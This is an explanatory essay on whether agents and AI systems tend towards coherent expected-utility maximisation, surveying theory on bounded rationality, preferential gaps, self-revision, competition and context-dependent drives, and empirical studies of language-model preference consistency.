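Many agents cannot find the nearest coherent probabilities because doing so takes too much computation. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who will win £100 if she names the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple facts that she already knows, so by the rules of probability she should be confident of it, but she isn't. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) suggest that people could use rates of incoherence as a guide when they are uncertain about logic and mathematics.

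Even storing coherent beliefs can be impractical. An agent with opinions about 50 logically independent propositions may need a probability for each of 2⁵⁰ combinations, which is more than a thousand trillion. Computer scientists reduce the number by assuming that many propositions are statistically independent, and save more work by looking only a few steps ahead. Some systems also put more computation into decisions with higher stakes. Such a system should make most of its mistakes when little is at stake, so its losses may be small even if it often chooses differently from a maximiser.

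*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) goes further and drops the requirement that an agent have coherent probabilities. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get (from 0 to 1), and then receives the actual reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, rules simple enough to compute in a limited time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward.

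The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It has evidence against every hypothesis that it keeps rejecting. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. In these tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

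For example, suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known payment x, which varies from round to round, or a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. An agent with unlimited computing power would calculate the digit, but a limited agent can't, so for practical purposes the digit is like a coin toss.

One hypothesis recommends the fixed payment and promises exactly x. The payment is always x, so the agent can't collect evidence against this hypothesis and after some point must estimate at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. When the agent tests it, the average reward is about 0.5, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same is true of 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5, so in the long run the agent must estimate at least the larger of x and 0.5. Since it doesn't overestimate, it must also earn that much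 on average. To do so, it must take the fixed payment when x is above 0.5 and the digit when x is below 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

The criterion also covers problems in which exact maximisation is impossible for any agent, however fast. Suppose one option yields 0.5, and the other yields 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew what it was going to choose would always want to choose the other option. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to choose the first option.

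To show that a computer can meet the conditions, Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that holds an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses its money and can no longer outbid the others. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance so that it can still bid from time to time, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero. The auction takes only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves need.

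If the agent can quickly identify an option that guarantees some reward in each round, its average reward will provably eventually be at least as high as the average guarantee. It therefore avoids Dutch books in the long run. It also learns to value an unpredictable option at its average reward, as an expected-utility maximiser would.

These guarantees concern small losses and hold only in the limit. An agent could choose badly for its first million rounds and still meet both conditions. It could also keep making mistakes forever, provided they became rare enough. The theory therefore gives no assurance about a single irreversible decision. Bounded optimality, an older approach by Stuart Russell and others, defines the ideal agent as the best program that a given machine could run. This doesn't require the agent to learn over an endless series of rounds, but such programs are generally hard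 to design.

The criterion also leaves largely open how an agent behaves towards others like it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Some pairs of agents that meet the criterion can learn to defect, while others can learn to cooperate, even though each agent cares only about its reward in the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents maximise expected utility where that is feasible, but aren't built on expected-utility maximisation. The rewards also come from outside the agent, so the theory assumes that there is already a number for how well the agent has done.

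### Many preferential gaps

The results about rewards and purchases assume numerical rewards or complete preferences, so they don't show whether an agent with preferential gaps is close to a maximiser. One of Thornley's readers argued that it is, since an agent with a gap seems to differ only slightly from a maximiser. Thornley agreed about an agent with a single gap, but replied that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that one with many gaps may behave quite differently from a maximiser.

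The width of the gaps matters more than their number. Suppose a delivery robot has no preference between two routes unless one is at least a second faster. It may have millions of gaps, but it never loses more than a second on a trip. More generally, suppose a set of utility functions describes an agent with gaps, and every function in the set is within δ of a single function u. If one option beats another by more than 2δ on u, it beats it on every function in the set, so the agent prefers it. The agent therefore never loses more than 2δ in any one choice, as measured by u, however many gaps it has.

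Wide gaps in an agent's preferences can leave its choices far from those of any expected-utility maximiser. Both utility functions of the woman with the Fabergé egg gave the egg 100 and a dollar 0.01, but one gave the album 90 and the other 110. Adding $500 to the egg would raise its value only to 105, so she would still have no preference between it and the album. Suppose we repeatedly restarted an agent like her, and it took the album half the time whether or not we added the $500. No utility function over these options would fit its choices or predict more than half of them.

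Within a single run, though, such an agent can look exactly like a maximiser. Suppose it knows which offers are coming and applies Thornley's Caprice Rule to whole policies, including randomised ones. Each policy has an expected value on each of the agent's two utility functions, and the agent picks a policy that no other available policy improves on. The argument behind the complete class theorem, with utility functions in place of possible worlds, then shows that the chosen policy maximises some weighted average of the two functions. The agent therefore acts as if it were maximising that average. For example, if the only choice is between the egg and the album and the agent keeps the egg, the function that favours the egg must have a weight of at least a half.

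The agent's preferences don't determine these weights. It may act on different weights after a restart, and its choices may not fit the old ones if it meets offers it didn't foresee. An agent with ten wide, unrelated gaps could make any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of choice, each of which would fit some maximiser. Many narrow gaps are therefore a small deviation when measured by losses, but many wide gaps are a large deviation for predicting the agent, because the predictor would also need to know how it chooses between options it can't compare.

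## Whether training, competition and self-revision make agents more coherent

An agent with cyclic preferences or badly distorted odds could lose something by staying as it is, but it becomes more like an expected-utility maximiser only if somebody or something responds to the loss by changing it. Grace describes three ways this might happen. The agent could revise its own preferences, its designers or its training could weed out wasteful behaviour, or more coherent agents could beat it in competition. She works out only self-revision in any detail and expects the other two to be similar.

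### Self-revision

In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes, so the original $5 membership would have served at least as well.

An observer could explain this by supposing that the program likes agreeing to things. But if the program wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, and gives money a different weight in each comparison, then it has paid for nothing by its own standards and has a reason to change. Grace illustrates the difference with two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We expect the couple who are arguing to drive off eventually.

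This is her reply to the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The objection is about what is logically possible, whereas she claims only that pressure towards coherence makes some behaviour more likely. Her reply requires the agent to have something like preferences inside it, and she grants that the argument may not apply to a system that merely tends to behave in certain ways.

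AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the main author, lists roughly what it takes for an agent to repair itself without outside help:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if this lies in the relation between many preferences that it can't easily inspect.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the repair a priority.
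- It responds to the loss by becoming consistent. It could instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since it lost it through a series of exchanges that were each worth making.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

A program that its developers have frozen after training doesn't meet the last condition, however clearly it sees the problem.

If an agent does repair itself, Grace expects it to end up much as it was, but less conflicted. Suppose it has no settled view on whether to trade between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. It is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. It will then waste fewer balls and so pursue them more effectively. She tentatively infers that agents generally become more goal-directed as they become more coherent. But an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other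 days isn't inconsistent, and has no reason of its own to change.

### Designers and training

An agent's owner may have a reason to change a pattern in its behaviour that the agent would leave alone. Someone who has refused to pay $13 for a red ball won't be pleased if her program buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Designers can therefore remove such patterns. But if their own preferences are inconsistent and they train the agent to match them, they can also leave in patterns that the agent would have removed. AI Impacts notes that when designers shape the agent, it's less clear whether coherence is an extra motive or whether they simply want the agent to share their preferences.

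Training can remove an inconsistency only if the loss it causes affects what the training process measures. Dithering should be easy to remove. In a passage on shard theory, an account of how learning produces values, *ricraz's shortform* (a thread of short posts by Ngo) describes a child who turns towards some juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back towards the juice. Learning should penalise this and favour a plan that settles on one of them. Inconsistencies between choices made months apart, or ones that seldom matter, are much harder to remove. If a mistake arises on average once in ten million deliveries and training covers a million, there is only about a 10% chance that it will occur during training.

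This is why Yudkowsky requires the optimisation to be both strong and general. He doesn't define these words exactly, but presumably the pressure has to be strong enough to remove fairly small losses and general enough to cover many kinds of problem. In Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, he gives a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been under such pressure. He gives two reasons, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of building such an agent tend to involve a lot of optimisation, and an agent that powerful would probably optimise itself anyway. He again allows an exception for a powerful system that runs known algorithms and can't modify itself or build other agents.

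The 75% doesn't require much confidence in either reason, since if each independently had a 50% chance of holding, there would be a 75% chance that at least one did. It is also only the probability of strong, general pressure, and an agent under such pressure could still keep inconsistencies that would take too many resources to remove. Shah found the claim hard to assess because he wasn't sure what "optimised" meant. If it meant only that nobody produces a powerful agent by accident, he would have put the probability above 95%. But known algorithms are also highly optimised in that sense, so Yudkowsky's exception wouldn't be an exception.

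### Competition

Competition removes incoherent agents only if coherence gives their rivals an overall advantage and successful agents become more common. Grace gives the example of a company that goes through three chief executives with different views. It may spend one week trying to expand into textiles and the next cutting everything outside its main business, and a company that kept to one plan would waste less.

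The advantage may be small, however. If an incoherent trader's wealth grows 0.1% a year more slowly than its rival's, its relative wealth takes almost 700 years to halve. If the gap is 1% a month, it takes less than six years. Competition between programs that companies can copy or replace within days could be much faster than competition between families or species.

Markets can also protect incoherent agents. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite work by Laibson and Yariv on how competitive markets protect preferences that don't fit expected utility, and by von Widekind on how such preferences can be stable under evolution. Markets might protect these agents through price competition. If one trader charges an agent with cyclic preferences $1 for each swap, another can offer the same swap for 90 cents, and so on until the price barely covers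 the cost of making the trade. The agent still pays for real costs such as taxi rides, but traders make little profit from its preferences.

Grace is cautious about how strong these pressures are. Hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution haven't stopped people from making the Allais choices. She doesn't think we can infer much about machines from this, because computers have quickly managed other things that took our ancestors a very long time, and because some apparent incoherence, such as hypocrisy, may benefit a social animal.

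### Bales on the costs and benefits of coherence

Bales reconstructs the coherence argument for systems that can do creative, scientific, economic and political work about as well as humans, and rejects all three of its claims. The first is that a system that violates any of the expected-utility axioms is open to exploitation, and the second is that these systems will avoid exploitation. The third, which is needed to make the conclusion useful, is that we learn something about a system's behaviour from knowing that it maximises expected utility.

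Exploitation arguments don't support every axiom, because for Continuity there is only Gustafsson's almost-pump. An agent that violates Continuity might pay the same penny to avoid a risk of 10%, 1% or 0.01%. Bales thinks a capable system could well be like this, for example if it gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people. A swindler might offer it infinite value for £100, but it would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether it could pursue infinite value better by spending the money another way. Bales rejects the claim about usefulness because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

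The remaining assumption is that capable systems will avoid exploitation. The argument for it is that human engineers, and eventually AI systems themselves, will work hard to make these systems competent, that commercial selection will favour competent systems, and that being exploitable makes a system less competent. Bales agrees that this will probably make systems less exploitable, but doubts that it will make them immune.

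Bales's first examples are institutions. Suppose a company has three directors. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If they vote on each pair, the board has cyclic preferences, although none of the directors does. Many boards decide by majority vote even though companies face fierce competition. Democracies compete with other states, and they can also end up with cyclic preferences as one government replaces another. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A more intelligent agent may make finer distinctions, which create more ways for its preferences to conflict. He describes all this as suggestive, which seems right, since we don't know how a board that used another voting method would have done.

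He then argues that immunity to exploitation is less useful than it seems. An agent gains nothing from protection against trades that nobody will offer. To exploit it, someone has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means. If its inconsistent preferences concern a rare mineral, for instance, the exploiter needs access to that mineral. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect the agent from threats, false information or a trader who understands the stock market better, so someone could exploit it in those ways instead.

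Making a system immune also takes effort that developers could have spent on something else, such as improving its understanding of financial markets. Immunity requires extra computation too, even if the system only approximates a maximiser.

Another drawback arises when an AI system trains its own successor. Suppose the original system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to drop one of these preferences. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it may pay to exchange C for A, which the original system likes less. The same problem arises whichever preference the original system drops.

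Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the benefits. But he undercounts the benefits by including only protection from other agents. Omohundro's taxi passenger and the hospital administrator both wasted money without an opponent, so an agent has a reason to remove inconsistencies of this kind even if nobody ever exploits it. This doesn't affect Bales's argument about the drawbacks.

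In his view, there remains only some pressure towards approximating an unexploitable agent. He thinks expected-utility theory can still be one of several models of advanced AI, alongside looser ideas about goals, game theory (for dealings between humans, institutions and machines) and perhaps predictive processing (a theory from cognitive science). He suggests that we might learn which utility functions to expect by looking at current training methods, or at general reasons to expect simple ones.

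### When a repair is worth making

A shop uses a program that makes a million buying decisions a year. In 40 of them, it pays £2 to switch supplier and then switches back, wasting £80 a year. An engineer could fix this for £2,000, but the repair would save only £400 over the five years the shop expects to use the program, so the owner leaves it as it is. If 1,000 shops use the same program, the repair would save them £400,000 between them.

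Now suppose that there is no such simple repair, and the program has to compare each decision with its earlier ones, at a cost of 0.02p a time. That comes to £200 a year for each shop, to prevent a loss of £80. This repair is a mistake however many shops use the program. In general, a repair is worth making when

(number of copies) × (years of use) × (yearly loss − yearly cost of checking) > one-off cost

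Yudkowsky's argument allows for this, because he expects optimisation to remove wasteful behaviour only if it can do so "at a reasonable computational cost". The balance can also change. If computing became four times cheaper, the check would cost £50 a year and the 1,000 shops would save £30,000 a year between them. If a supplier noticed the pattern and triggered it a hundred times as often, each shop would lose £8,000 a year, so even a single shop would find the engineer worth paying for. So we should expect agents to become more coherent where losses are frequent, checks are cheap and many copies of the agent share the benefit, and to stay incoherent elsewhere.

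### Context-dependent drives

Some writers doubt that an agent that keeps removing its inconsistencies would become a maximiser. In the online essay *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod argues that a single, fixed utility function is a poor model of intelligent systems in general. DragonGod instead draws on shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed. On this view, an agent's values are drives that particular situations activate, and that grew stronger because they led to reward in the past. For example, the sight of a dog may make a woman want to stop and play with it, even though she has no general plan to maximise her time with dogs.

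DragonGod's main evidence is that mammals seem to value fear, play, friendship and love for their own sake, although these presumably evolved because they helped mammals to survive and reproduce. DragonGod accepts that agents avoid obvious waste, but argues that this changes how they act on their drives and doesn't replace the drives with one utility function. One reader suggests that such an agent matures as its drives stop interfering with each other. It still wouldn't become a maximiser in every respect, because that would require changes to itself that its existing preferences oppose. DragonGod asks a critic whether they would take a pill that turned them into a maximiser of one simple utility function.

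Critics answer that people who would refuse the pill might still build a maximiser. One points out that we could, though inefficiently, put any mind inside a loop that compares plans and carries out the best. DragonGod replies that we can find sophisticated systems only by search processes such as training, which don't produce maximisers, and that nobody knows how to design a competent one directly. This looks like a claim about present engineering, and it could stop being true.

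The two sides make different predictions about training. Suppose a household robot will use ten minutes of battery time to clean a table in the kitchen, but won't use even two minutes per table in the hall. It could clean more tables by moving battery time from the kitchen to the hall. If we train it on whole days with a single battery, a defender of convergence expects the most time it will spend per table to become similar in both rooms. If the two limits remain far apart after long training, that supports the view that the robot has separate drives. DragonGod, who describes the whole essay as low-confidence speculation, asks for evidence on which environments select for coherence and whether systems become more coherent with further training or greater size. Researchers have since begun to test this. DragonGod also calls for studies of the internal workings of game-playing systems such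 as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five.

### Coalitions and economies

Ngo's 2025 idea of coalitional agency also divides an agent into parts, but these parts are more like agents themselves. They have their own goals and form a larger agent by making decisions together. The rules they use matter a lot, because if the coalition just added up how much each member claimed to want something, every member would have a reason to exaggerate.

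An economy is a coalition of this kind, and it can violate Independence, an observation Anna Salamon takes from Scott Garrabrant in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*. Suppose Ann has £60 and wants a road, Ben has £50 and wants a park, and whoever can pay more decides. They build the road. But suppose there is also a small chance of a flood. Ann worries about floods and spends £20 on sandbags, which leaves her with £40. If the flood doesn't come, Ben can outbid her, and they build the park. The risk of a flood has changed what the economy chooses when there is no flood.

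A defender of convergence could say that Ann and Ben waste effort by competing for influence, and that they would do better to agree permanently on how much weight each has, much as Wentworth and Lorell's two pizza eaters gained from a contract. The pair would then act as a maximiser of a weighted average. However, Ann may not want a permanent agreement, because she can't know in advance which risks she will care about. We could test whether a machine has fixed its weights by restoring it to the same starting state, adding a risk unrelated to the choice at hand, and seeing whether it chooses differently. A coalition that is still bargaining might choose differently, but one with fixed weights would not.

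### Whether minds can mature into something else

Salamon mainly asks why people and language models sometimes act like utility maximisers. They may be converging on what any sufficiently intelligent mind would become. But people also happened to discover a simple mathematical theory of such agents and adopted it as an ideal, and language models may be imitating what people have written about it. Or both may be developing into something else that resembles a maximiser only from close up, just as the surface of a sphere looks flat up close.

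She suspects that there are several simple theories of how to be a mind, each of which reinforces itself for a time. An agent that believes it should maximise expected utility gets better at doing so, and an agent with a different ideal might get better at that. She doesn't know whether this is true, but says a demonstration of another stable kind of mind would convince her. Economies are a possible example because they become more powerful without a fixed utility function, but she knows of no theory of how an economy protects itself from invaders and thieves. She adds that there is also no theory of how a maximiser stops parts of its own hardware from taking on new goals.

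One argument for convergence, from Steven Byrnes, is that, other things equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have more effect on it than agents that also care about, say, behaving well or leaving humans in control. But he doubts that an agent with both kinds of concern would lose the second kind by thinking harder, because it would have no reason to make itself stop caring about something it cares about.

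Salamon replies that an agent which cares only about the future might still create agents unlike itself. A mind that wants only to map one branch of mathematics may get the best results from researchers who love mathematics in general, because supervising them closely would take a lot of resources. The first agent would then have a large effect on the future, but most minds in it wouldn't share that agent's goal.

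Developers could test Salamon's suggestion by training several groups of models on texts that describe different ideals of a good mind, then making all the models more capable. If the groups came to resemble each other, and all began to make choices that fit one stable utility function, that would be evidence for convergence. If each group moved closer to its own ideal, that would favour Salamon's view. The groups would need to face the same problems and the same penalties for waste, or the comparison would mostly reflect differences in training.

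### Armstrong's agents that aim for a range

Stuart Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes an agent that may revise itself and still not become a maximiser. The agent wants its expected utility to lie within a certain range. Formally, it maximises f(E(U)), where E(U) is the expected value of a utility function U, and f neither always increases nor always decreases as E(U) rises.

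Suppose three actions yield utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. Someone will remove one action at random, and the agent must plan in advance how to choose between the remaining two. It could plan to take 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. This is a cycle, but its expected utility is (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, which is within the range. The reverse cycle also gives 5. The other six plans that don't involve a coin toss all fit a ranking of the actions. Each differs from one of the cycles in a single choice, which changes the expected utility by 5/3 or 10/3 and takes it out of the range. So without a coin toss, only a cyclic plan gives the agent the expected utility it wants.

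This agent doesn't need to commit to a cycle. It can wait to see which action disappears, take the option worth 5 if that remains, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10. But if the utilities are 0, 4 and 11, it may be left with 0 and 4, and then it can get at most 4. So it prefers to commit in advance to a cycle, which still averages 5. Armstrong says in the discussion that agents of this type are highly unstable and usually change into something else very quickly. They show that self-revision doesn't always lead to maximisation, but they are not a stable alternative to it.

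An agent that only wants its expected utility to reach some minimum can always satisfy that aim by maximising, so nothing stops it from becoming a maximiser.

A defender of convergence can reasonably doubt that anyone wants a machine like Armstrong's. Someone who wants her house to be between 18 and 22 degrees wants this every day, and a system that tosses a coin each morning between 10 and 30 degrees doesn't satisfy her, although its average is 20. If we give a temperature inside the range a utility of 1 and any other temperature a utility of 0, a heating system that maximises expected utility does what she wants. Given a choice between a certain 20 degrees and the coin toss, the maximiser takes the 20 degrees, while Armstrong's agent is indifferent. Armstrong had hoped that aiming for a range would prevent extreme plans, but he concedes that his agent could follow an extreme plan and add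 enough deliberate inefficiency to bring the average down.

### Coherence and limited computing power

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it can be rational for an agent with limited computing power to be incoherent. They cite Camara's result that, for many utility functions, no agent can compute choices in a reasonable time that both satisfy the axioms and maximise the function. An agent with such a function can approximately maximise it by accepting some inconsistency. If the agent satisfies the axioms exactly, its choices may not even come close to maximising the function.

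A courier with 20 addresses to visit can put them in more than two million trillion orders. Her choices are perfectly consistent if she always delivers in alphabetical order, but she usually drives much less if she always goes to the nearest remaining address. That second rule isn't consistent. For example, if she has three addresses on a straight road, 3 miles west, 2 miles east and 10 miles east of her starting point, she goes 2 miles east, back to the western address and then out to the far one, 20 miles in all. If we add an address 1 mile west, the same rule takes her to both western addresses first, and she drives only 16 miles. She could have followed that route with three addresses, so she wasted 4 miles, but a delivery company would still prefer her rule to alphabetical order.

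Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want developers to build systems that are coherent only within a particular task, as tools are. Giving such a system a different reward for each task isn't enough, because if it adds up the rewards from all its tasks, it has an incentive to steer users towards easy instructions. They propose complete preferences within any fixed sequence of tasks and preferential gaps between different sequences, but say it's unclear how to train this into large systems. A defender of convergence might answer that customers will want assistants that weigh one task against another, for example when two urgent jobs need the same hour of computing time.

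The defender can argue that more computing power makes agents more coherent as well as more competent, since a courier with a better route-finding program drives less and also makes fewer mistakes like the 4-mile detour. This is plausible for any fixed set of problems, but agents with more computing power usually take on harder problems too. We could test the effect by giving the same system more time and counting its inconsistencies on both the old problems and the hardest ones it now attempts. If the count falls only on the old problems, the system is becoming more coherent on familiar work but remains about as inconsistent as before at the limit of its abilities.

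## What tests of AI systems have found

Since at least 2023, researchers have tested whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, choose consistently. Some later studies also test whether more capable models choose more consistently. In some tests, researchers ask models which of two outcomes they prefer. Other tests measure how models divide a budget, which tasks they take on, how much their mistakes vary between attempts, or how fully they use their abilities. "Coherent" means something different in each kind of test, and few of them measure whether a model satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

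### Forced choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or seeing global poverty fall by 10%. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama. They had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the two options.

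Models often answer the same question differently on different attempts, so a single fixed utility for each outcome can't reproduce their answers. Mazeika and colleagues instead use a random-utility model. The utility of each outcome x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x), and the model picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. If the variation follows a normal distribution, then

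P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model picks x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. The team found the averages and variances that best fitted some of a model's answers, then checked how well they predicted the rest.

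The predictions became steadily more accurate, and cycles rarer, as models scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for an agent that tosses a coin for each pair.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They used four narrower sets of outcomes and fitted utilities separately for each model on each set. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and no fit fell below 88.9%. The regularity is therefore not limited to the models of 2024. But the comparisons may have been fairly easy, because three of the four sets concern numbers of people or animals saved, and a rule as simple as "save more"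 might already predict many of the answers.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave more confident answers, which they treat as a sign of completeness. But a forced choice can't show whether a model satisfies Completeness, because the model must answer even if it has a preferential gap. For example, when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference, but it could also be how GPT-4o responds when it has a preferential gap.

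Either indifference or a gap in its preferences could explain GPT-4o's answers. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should take $3,100 over the car. If it still answers "A" in both orders at $3,100 and at $4,000, it has a gap, and perhaps a wide one. The amounts in the example are too far apart to distinguish the two. Averaging over both orders also made the utilities fit much better, which Mazeika and colleagues count as further evidence of indifference, but averaging would remove a bias towards "A" whatever had caused it.

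"Utility Engineering" tested for expected utility with lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. It estimated utilities from how often a model picked one outcome over another, not from choices between lotteries as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, so a lottery's utility did not have to equal the average utility of its prizes. The two agreed more closely in models with higher MMLU scores, including when the question left the probabilities unstated. For example, models valued a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election at roughly the average of their values for victories by the individual candidates. This is good evidence of a trend towards expected utility in models' stated preferences, but the agreement was not exact.

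In another experiment, models assigned values to the events in 20 short stories, where an early event made a good or bad ending more likely. In larger models, the value of the early event was closer to what the values and chances of the endings implied. The fit was much worse when the researchers made the chances unrealistic, such as when hard work made promotion less likely. The models also answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

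These results fit the prediction that more capable systems are more coherent, but they don't support the usual explanation, that inconsistent agents fall prey to money pumps or waste resources, because none of the models lost anything by answering inconsistently. Larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues suggest is because their training texts overlap. A model can learn from human writing which outcomes people consider better, and so reproduce a fairly consistent ranking without any pressure to avoid such losses. Salamon similarly suggests that language models may be imitating what people have written.

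The study found that a simple linear formula applied to a model's internal activity could predict the fitted utilities. In larger models, the formula did almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. Larger models therefore contain the information needed to rank the outcomes, but this doesn't show that they use it when they act.

### Wording, order and neutral answers

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* concerns human lives. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

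U(N) = a ln(N) + b

If two countries have the same a, but b is higher by d for one of them, one life there is worth e^(d/a) lives in the other. If d is 0.46, for example, the exchange rate is about 1.6 to 1 when a is 1 and about 10 to 1 when a is 0.2. A small preference between countries can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate in a model whose choices depend little on the number of people saved. Someone who makes a small donation to whichever disaster appeal she sees, regardless of the number of victims, would also appear to have extreme exchange rates.

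*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether the preference between countries depends on the format of the question, by asking for ratings of the same countries on a scale. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the ratings formed a hierarchy of countries, as in the original study. Most of the hierarchy disappeared when a fifth, neutral point let the model value the lives equally. One reader who reran part of the original experiment also found much weaker preferences between nations and religions after rewording the question to make clear who would not be saved. According to one of the original researchers, the exchange rates also moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

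A maximiser that is indifferent between countries could still pick the same one every time it has to choose. The results with the neutral option therefore suggest that forced choices can make a way of breaking ties look like a preference, but they don't show that GPT-4o lacks a utility function.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording affected their results. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long records of programming work. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these changes. This result and the critics' results can both be right because the 500 outcomes vary so widely, from an asteroid impact to a kayak. A ranking with such large differences can stay much the same while many close comparisons change, including whether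 two countries' citizens count equally.

Newer models have shown the same sensitivity. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-Nano and Gemma-4-31B with a standard measure of how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff. Reversing the order of the nine possible answers to each question made GPT-5.4-Nano and Gemma appear less generous on average, but GPT-5.4 appear more generous. The scores also depended on whether the prompt asked a model to choose for itself or to predict what others would choose.

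*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) adds that the effects of wording are hard to predict. Two instructions that appear to mean the same thing can strengthen or weaken a model's bias towards, for example, the option it sees first, often for no obvious reason. An observer can average over both orders of two options, but there is no complete list of wordings to average over.

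Inconsistency is also easier to find when models give numbers. Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay $40 for a kettle and $25 for a toaster. It should then estimate that she would pay $15 to exchange the toaster for the kettle. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models on comparisons like this and concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises the models' judgements. The models were estimating another person's preferences, so the study doesn't show that their own choices are inconsistent. The result still matters for an assistant that buys things on someone's behalf, because the customer can lose money through mismatched exchange rates in the same way that Alice lost her apples.

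*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains some of this by arguing that a model may contain several rankings, and that cycles in its answers are a sign of these rankings and not just noise to remove. If a model ranks hotels sometimes by price, sometimes by comfort and sometimes by location, each answer fits a sensible ranking, but the most common answers can form a cycle, like the company directors' votes in Bales's example. Several rankings together predicted the models' choices better than one did. Adding rankings makes a description more flexible, so the improvement is most convincing on choices that weren't used to fit it.

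### Choosing which task to do

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models from ten providers to choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen one, because a model that chooses between objects, such as a kayak and a horse, receives neither. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One experiment used 200 questions, 180 of them from the website Quora, and another used 180 work assignments from GDPval, a collection of realistic professional tasks.

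On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. But some models strongly favoured the first option or the second, and a model that always picks by position will form cycles by chance when the order is random. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position biases, the correlation on the questions was −0.60. The correlation based only on the models' ranks weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On the work assignments, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which with only 13 models could easily be due to chance.

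Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models because they consider cycles incoherent whatever causes them. Mazeika and colleagues treat a bias towards one position as indifference and average it away. How much coherence appears to grow with capability depends partly on which of them is right. A model that is indifferent between three tasks and breaks ties by position can form a cycle without violating Transitivity. Researchers could tell a tie from a real cycle by making one task slightly more attractive and checking whether the model then chooses it in both positions.

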